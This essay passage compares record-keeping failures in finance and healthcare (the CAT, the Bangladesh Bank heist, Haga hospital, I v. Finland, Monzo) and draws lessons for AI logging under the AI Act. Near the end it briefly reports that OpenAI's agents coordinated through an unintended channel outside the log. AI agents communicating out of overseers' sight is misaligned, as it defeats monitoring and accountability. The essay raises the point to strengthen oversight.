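A broker could comply with Rule 17a-4 by keeping perfect records that nobody reads. A hospital might comply with HIPAA's wording while keeping a log that any administrator can edit. The position under Article 12 of the AI Act is similar.

Write-once storage also has to be switched on. In June 2023 J.P. Morgan Securities agreed to pay $4 million after permanently deleting about 47 million emails and other messages from early 2018. Staff believed that the company storing the messages had locked them against deletion for three years, but the lock was missing for one email domain. The SEC found that in at least 12 investigations the firm couldn't produce messages officials had requested. As in OpenAI's loss of three months of audit entries, one wrong setting caused the loss and nobody noticed in time.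 An operator can check for this by regularly trying to delete a dummy entry and confirming that the deletion fails.

### Too much personal data in one place

The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) is a single log of orders in US shares and options. In July 2012, the SEC adopted Rule 613, which required the exchanges to build it, and in November 2016 it approved their plan. Before the CAT, regulators pulled data from several incomplete systems. They couldn't practically follow an order from start to finish as brokers split it up and passed it between markets, according to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026).

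The plan also called for details of the customers behind the orders. Critics objected that a database with the identities and trades of millions of investors would be an obvious target, and it didn't help that hackers had broken into the SEC's own system for company filings in 2016. Some investors sued in 2024, arguing that the collection was an unreasonable search. The SEC gave way in stages:

| Date | Personal details that brokers had to report |
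|---|---|
| November 2016 | Name, address, date of birth, Social Security or taxpayer number, account number |
| March 2020 | Name, address and year of birth |
| February 2025 | The same, but only for foreign individuals without a US number and for legal entities |
| January 2026 | None of these, and the CAT's operator must delete those it already holds |

In 2025 the SEC cited attackers' growing sophistication rather than an actual theft from the CAT. It also said regulators could get the names fairly efficiently without storing them. They can see which account identifiers belong to a customer, then ask the broker that reported the account who the customer is.

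This works because the CAT still gives each customer one anonymous ID across all brokers. The SEC describes how the system creates it:

1. The broker transforms the customer's Social Security number into an interim value.
2. It sends this value, apart from the customer's other details, to a subsystem that does nothing except create IDs.
3. The subsystem transforms the value again, and the result becomes the customer's ID. The broker never learns it.
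4. The CAT attaches the ID to the customer's orders.

Every broker must produce the same interim value for the same person, or one customer would get several IDs. That makes the interim value sensitive, because a thief with a broker's software could try all billion possible Social Security numbers to find the one that produces a given value. The second transformation protects the final IDs from this attack as long as its workings stay secret.

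The industry disagreed about how much customer information the CAT should hold. A group representing financial firms suggested that the separate customer database might not be needed, and noted that about $35.5 million of the CAT's 2025 budget went to customer information. The New York Stock Exchange argued that removing the IDs would cost more than it saved, because regulators would have to send brokers more requests for data.

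Cost has since become as important a concern as privacy. The exchanges first approved a 2025 budget of about $249 million, according to the SEC. In March 2026 the SEC allowed the exchanges to delete data older than three years and relaxed several deadlines. It expected these changes to save $50 million to $70 million a year compared with the 2025 budget, according to RegAlert's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs* (2026).

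In November 2026 the SEC proposed a possibly larger change. It would take over the CAT from 29 exchanges and associations and pay for it with money from Congress. The SEC is accepting comments until 25 January 2027 (Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026)). An overseer that owns the log doesn't have to ask the operators for it, but has to protect it from thieves. Because the CAT no longer holds names, a theft from the SEC would do less harm than under the 2016 plan.

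The hospital can divide data the way the CAT does. In the earlier design, the hospital kept one table linking tokens such as T-88 to patients. A health regulator that collected logs from many hospitals would not need a central table if each hospital kept its own and answered requests about individual tokens. But each request would reveal to the hospital which patient or clinician the regulator was interested in, which is a small problem in a routine inquiry but a serious one if the hospital is the suspect.

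Removing identities from AI logs is harder than removing them from trading records. An order to buy 100 shares consists of fixed fields, so deleting the name field removes the name. A prompt is free text, so a name may appear anywhere in it, and the rest of the text may identify the person even without the name. It can also be harder for a regulator to find out who an AI user is, because brokers have to know who their customers are, whereas a chatbot company may have only an email address.

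### Records that intruders suppressed

In February 2016, thieves posing as Bangladesh's central bank instructed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to pay out the central bank's dollars. They sent the instructions over SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment messages. SWIFT had no mandatory security rules for its customers until 2017, but Bangladesh Bank's software did keep a database of the messages it sent and print confirmations overnight.

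On the morning of Friday 5 February, an official found the printer tray empty. He couldn't print the messages manually either, and assumed it was an ordinary fault. Friday is part of the weekend in Bangladesh, so he went home, according to his complaint to the police (reported by Insurance Journal, 2016).

The printer had nothing to print because malware had interfered with the confirmations and the database. The thieves then used other malware to delete the evidence, according to a US criminal complaint quoted in PYMNTS's *Anatomy Of A Bank Heist, SWIFT-ly Done By Phishers*. They tried to steal nearly $1 billion. About $81 million reached accounts in the Philippines, and a bank in Sri Lanka stopped another $20 million.

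The Philippine central bank imposed a fine of one billion pesos, about $21 million at the time, on the bank that had received the $81 million. In 2018, US prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, over this theft and other attacks (U.S. Department of Justice, *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks*). In Bangladesh the criminal case is still open. Naya Diganta's *আতিউরসহ অভিযুক্ত ৬৪ জন* reported in June 2026 that a draft charge sheet accused 64 people, including Bangladesh Bank's former governor. In November the court postponed the investigators' report for the hundredth time (bdnews24, 2026). An AI operator that kept its logs only for the AI Act's six months would have had none left to give an investigation this long.

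Network intruders can't remove printed pages, but these intruders stopped the pages from being printed. The official could see the empty tray on the first morning but had no reason to treat it as an alarm. A hospital that expects a heartbeat signal from its logger every minute needs a rule for what happens when one doesn't arrive, including at weekends. If the only response is to restart the logger, an intruder can work undetected all weekend, as these intruders did.

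The thieves could suppress the central bank's copy of the instructions, but the New York Fed, which had received them, kept its own. Comparing the gateway's log with the booking system's relies on the same kind of independent record. This protection is weaker for AI systems because some of what they do has no counterparty. When an agent gives a clerk bad advice, no other institution receives a copy, loses money or asks questions.

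### Records that nobody reviewed

Memorial Healthcare System runs six hospitals in Florida. From April 2011 to April 2012, somebody used the login of a former employee of an affiliated doctor's office to open Memorial's patient records every day, affecting 80,000 people. Other improper access by staff brought the total to 115,143, and the exposed data included Social Security numbers. The access led to identity theft and false tax returns, according to Foley Hoag's *Want to Know Why Memorial Healthcare Systems Is Paying HHS OCR*.

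The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces HIPAA, mainly faulted Memorial for having no working procedure to withdraw access that people no longer needed and for not regularly reviewing its records of activity. Memorial's own risk analyses had identified the second problem repeatedly between 2007 and 2012. Memorial paid $5.5 million to settle the case without a formal finding of violations, according to HHS's *$5.5 million HIPAA settlement shines light on the importance of audit controls* (2017).

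A simple program that compared the logins in use with a list of people who had left would have caught this on the first day, provided that the doctor's office told Memorial when people left. The equivalent problem with AI is a credential that still works after the hospital has retired the agent it belonged to.

The volume of access at Memorial is a less useful guide to setting limits for agents. Opening 80,000 patients' records over a year works out to about 220 a day, which is suspicious for one person in a doctor's office. But a scheduling agent could open 220 records in an hour of ordinary work. Its limits have to be based on the task, so it should open T-88's record only if a clerk has asked it to book something for T-88.

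In May 2025 another Florida hospital group, BayCare, agreed to pay HHS $800,000 in a similar case. A patient had complained that a stranger contacted her with photographs of her medical records and a video of someone scrolling through them. The login used to access her records belonged to a former employee of an outside doctor's practice. One of the alleged violations was again a failure to review activity records regularly.

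In 2018, HagaZiekenhuis, a hospital in The Hague, found that 197 employees had opened the record of a well-known patient. Its internal report counted 100 of them as unauthorised, which the hospital later corrected to 85. *Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete* (2019), the decision by the Dutch privacy regulator Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, explains that the GDPR requires appropriate security and that Dutch healthcare standards spell out what that means for logs. Each entry must show the event, the time, the patient, the user and, where it applies, the person on whose behalf the user acted. Neither of the two AI log formats compared earlier has a field for that last item.

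The problem at Haga was that the hospital rarely checked its log, which recorded every action in its patient-record system. From January to October 2018, it proactively checked the log for only one patient, who was famous. It checked six more because patients or employees asked. It planned to check six randomly chosen patients a year in the future.

The regulator called one or a few checks a year plainly insufficient. Haga had 158,000 first outpatient visits in 2017. If each was by a different person, a given patient's log had about a 1 in 26,000 chance of being among the six checked. The hospital replied that the work was slow because, for each line of the log, an employee had to find out whether the person who opened the record was treating the patient. The first three steps of a review took about eight hours, and that was only a third to a half of the job. At 16 hours per review, checking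 all 158,000 patients' logs by hand would take about 1,400 employees working full time for a year.

The regulator didn't ask for that. It accepted Haga's proposal for a weekly review of every use of the emergency override, a button that lets employees open a record they aren't normally allowed to see if they give a reason. It expected the hospital to look for software that could help check ordinary access. It also held that random samples and complaints are not enough by themselves, because neither is a systematic search for misuse.

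Most of Haga's work was necessary because the log didn't show why the employee was looking at a record. AI operators can avoid this by including in each request for a record the number of the prompt that led to it. A program can then check within seconds, for every booking, whether the patient in entry 3 is the patient in entry 2.

The regulator fined Haga €460,000 for reviewing its logs poorly and for letting employees log in with only a password. It also threatened further penalties of up to €300,000 if the hospital did not improve by October 2019. A court reduced the fine to €350,000 in 2021, according to Enforcement Tracker. Another Dutch hospital, OLVG, also reviewed its automatic access logs too rarely and didn't always require a second proof of identity (EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines OLVG hospital for inadequate protection of medical records*).

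Patients can also sue. Oostveen and Rijsenbrij (2023), in *Ziekenhuis aansprakelijk voor schade door onrechtmatige inzage medewerkster in patiëntendossier*, comment on a Dutch judgment from September 2022 that held a hospital liable for the harm caused when an employee unlawfully opened a patient's record, partly because the hospital had not checked its logs adequately. An unread log may therefore not protect an AI operator in the Netherlands, and may help prove that the operator could have noticed the harm and didn't.

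### Records that could not show who looked

Haga's password logins also weakened the log, because an entry showed whose account opened the record but not necessarily who was at the computer. In an older Finnish case, the log couldn't even identify the account.

The applicant, known only as I, was a nurse from 1989 to 1994 at a public hospital that also treated her for HIV. In early 1992 she began to suspect that her colleagues knew about her HIV. At the time, any employee could look up patients in the register. The hospital then restricted access and registered her under a false name. It did not renew her contract.

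In 1996 a patient at a Finnish hospital asked the authorities to find out who had opened her file. The hospital couldn't tell, because its system logged only the five most recent times a file was opened, recorded the department but not the person, and deleted these log entries when the file went back to the archive. Finnish law required the hospital to protect patient records against unlawful access but had no detailed rule about access logs.

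She sued and lost. The Finnish Court of Appeal believed her account of her colleagues' remarks but found no firm evidence that anyone had opened the file unlawfully, and it ordered her to pay the other side's costs. In *I v. Finland* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found a violation of her right to respect for private life. It objected that she had been required to prove something that the hospital's own poor records made impossible to prove. She received €8,000 for distress, €5,771.80 for the costs she had been ordered to pay and €20,000 for her legal expenses.

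The Finnish government had argued that a hospital can't check every request in advance, because doctors often need records urgently. That is true, and it is a good reason to keep a log, which delays nobody. The government also pointed out that the applicant could claim compensation, but the European Court of Human Rights considered this insufficient because the law had to offer practical protection against unauthorised access in the first place.

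The judgment does not require every system to have an access log. The judges said that the patient would have been in a better position if the hospital had either restricted her file to the people treating her or logged everyone who opened it. The case also concerned a state's duties, because the hospital was public, so the judgment binds a private AI company only indirectly, through national law.

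AI logs can easily have the same defects. A system that overwrites old entries when its storage fills up has the same fault as one that keeps only five consultations, though it keeps more entries. Like a consultation signed "eye clinic", an approval signed "clinician" does not identify the person responsible.

For 12 years after the nurse's complaint, the missing log entries hurt her and helped the hospital. Nian and colleagues would class her question as undecidable from the log. If a court treats "undecidable" as "not proved", the operator benefits from recording less. If courts made operators explain missing entries, as the Strasbourg judges in effect did, operators would have an incentive to record more.

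### Secrets written into logs by accident

In August 2019 the British bank Monzo announced that it had been writing some customers' card PINs into its log files. Monzo normally kept PINs where very few employees could reach them. But when customers used certain app features, the software also copied their PINs into logs that engineers read as part of their job. About 480,000 customers were affected. The bank discovered this on a Friday, updated its app by the next morning and had deleted the PINs by Monday. It found no sign of fraud and advised the customers to change their PINs.

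The log files were encrypted, but the engineers had permission to read them. Hashing the PINs would not have helped much either, because a four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possible values.

Under the GDPR, this kind of mistake can lead to large fines even if no one steals the data. In September 2024 the Irish privacy regulator fined Meta €91 million for storing users' passwords unencrypted on internal systems, where employees could have searched them.

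Monzo could clean up in a weekend because its logs allowed deletion. Storage locked for six years would have kept the PINs for that long, which is another reason for an AI operator not to lock the text of its entries for six years. Monzo's error was also easier to fix than most errors in AI logs will be, because its engineers could find and remove the code that copied the PINs, whereas a password that a clerk types into a prompt doesn't come from faulty code.

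### Whether the rules reduce harm

Fines are poor evidence of how well logs prevent snooping, because regulators write about the hospitals that failed and not about the snooping that was prevented. Comparing what people do with and without some part of a logging system gives better evidence.

Haga is a rough test of whether logging alone deters unauthorised access. The hospital recorded every action, yet at least 85 employees looked at the famous patient's record without authorisation. More might have looked without the log, but a log that almost nobody reads evidently doesn't deter many people.

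Reading the log and reacting quickly seems to work much better. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access to Protected Health Information* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) studied 444 employees of a large US hospital whom monitoring software had caught opening records without authorisation. About half received an email warning soon afterwards. About 40% of those who got no warning opened records without authorisation again, compared with 2% of those who got the email.

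That is a very large effect for an email. However, the trial was not randomised, took place at one hospital and measured only repeat offences, and Culbertson ran a company that sells such monitoring software. The trial also provides little evidence about AI agents, which don't fear for their jobs. But the people who read AI logs are in almost the same situation as the people in the trial, and a hospital could start sending its analysts such emails at once.

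The evidence on Rule 17a-4 is mostly about whether firms comply with it. In December 2016 FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, fined 12 firms a total of $14.4 million for keeping large numbers of records in alterable form. The write-once requirement was almost 20 years old by then, and some of the firms were among the largest in the industry. Finding out whether write-once storage prevents fraud would be much harder, because deterred frauds leave no trace and firms subject to the rule differ in many other ways from those that aren't.

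The rule has also encouraged employees to communicate outside the official record. Between December 2021 and late 2024, the SEC imposed more than $2 billion in penalties on over 100 firms whose employees had discussed business on personal phones and apps such as WhatsApp, where the firms kept no record. Many of those employees probably just found the apps convenient. But people have the most reason to hide the messages that investigators most want to read, and protecting the official archive doesn't recover messages that were never in it. OpenAI's agents similarly coordinated through a channel that the company had not intended, so an AI operator has to look for traffic outside the log as well as protect what is in it.

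The SEC approved the CAT in 2016 because it expected better data to significantly improve surveillance and investigations. Ten years later, it has decided that it can manage without names, addresses, or any trades that are more than three years old. The CAT still serves its main purpose of following orders across markets, but the SEC spent years collecting data that it now considers not worth the risk or the expense. An AI regulator that is unsure whether it needs a kind of personal data could leave that data with the operators from the start and ask for it case by case.
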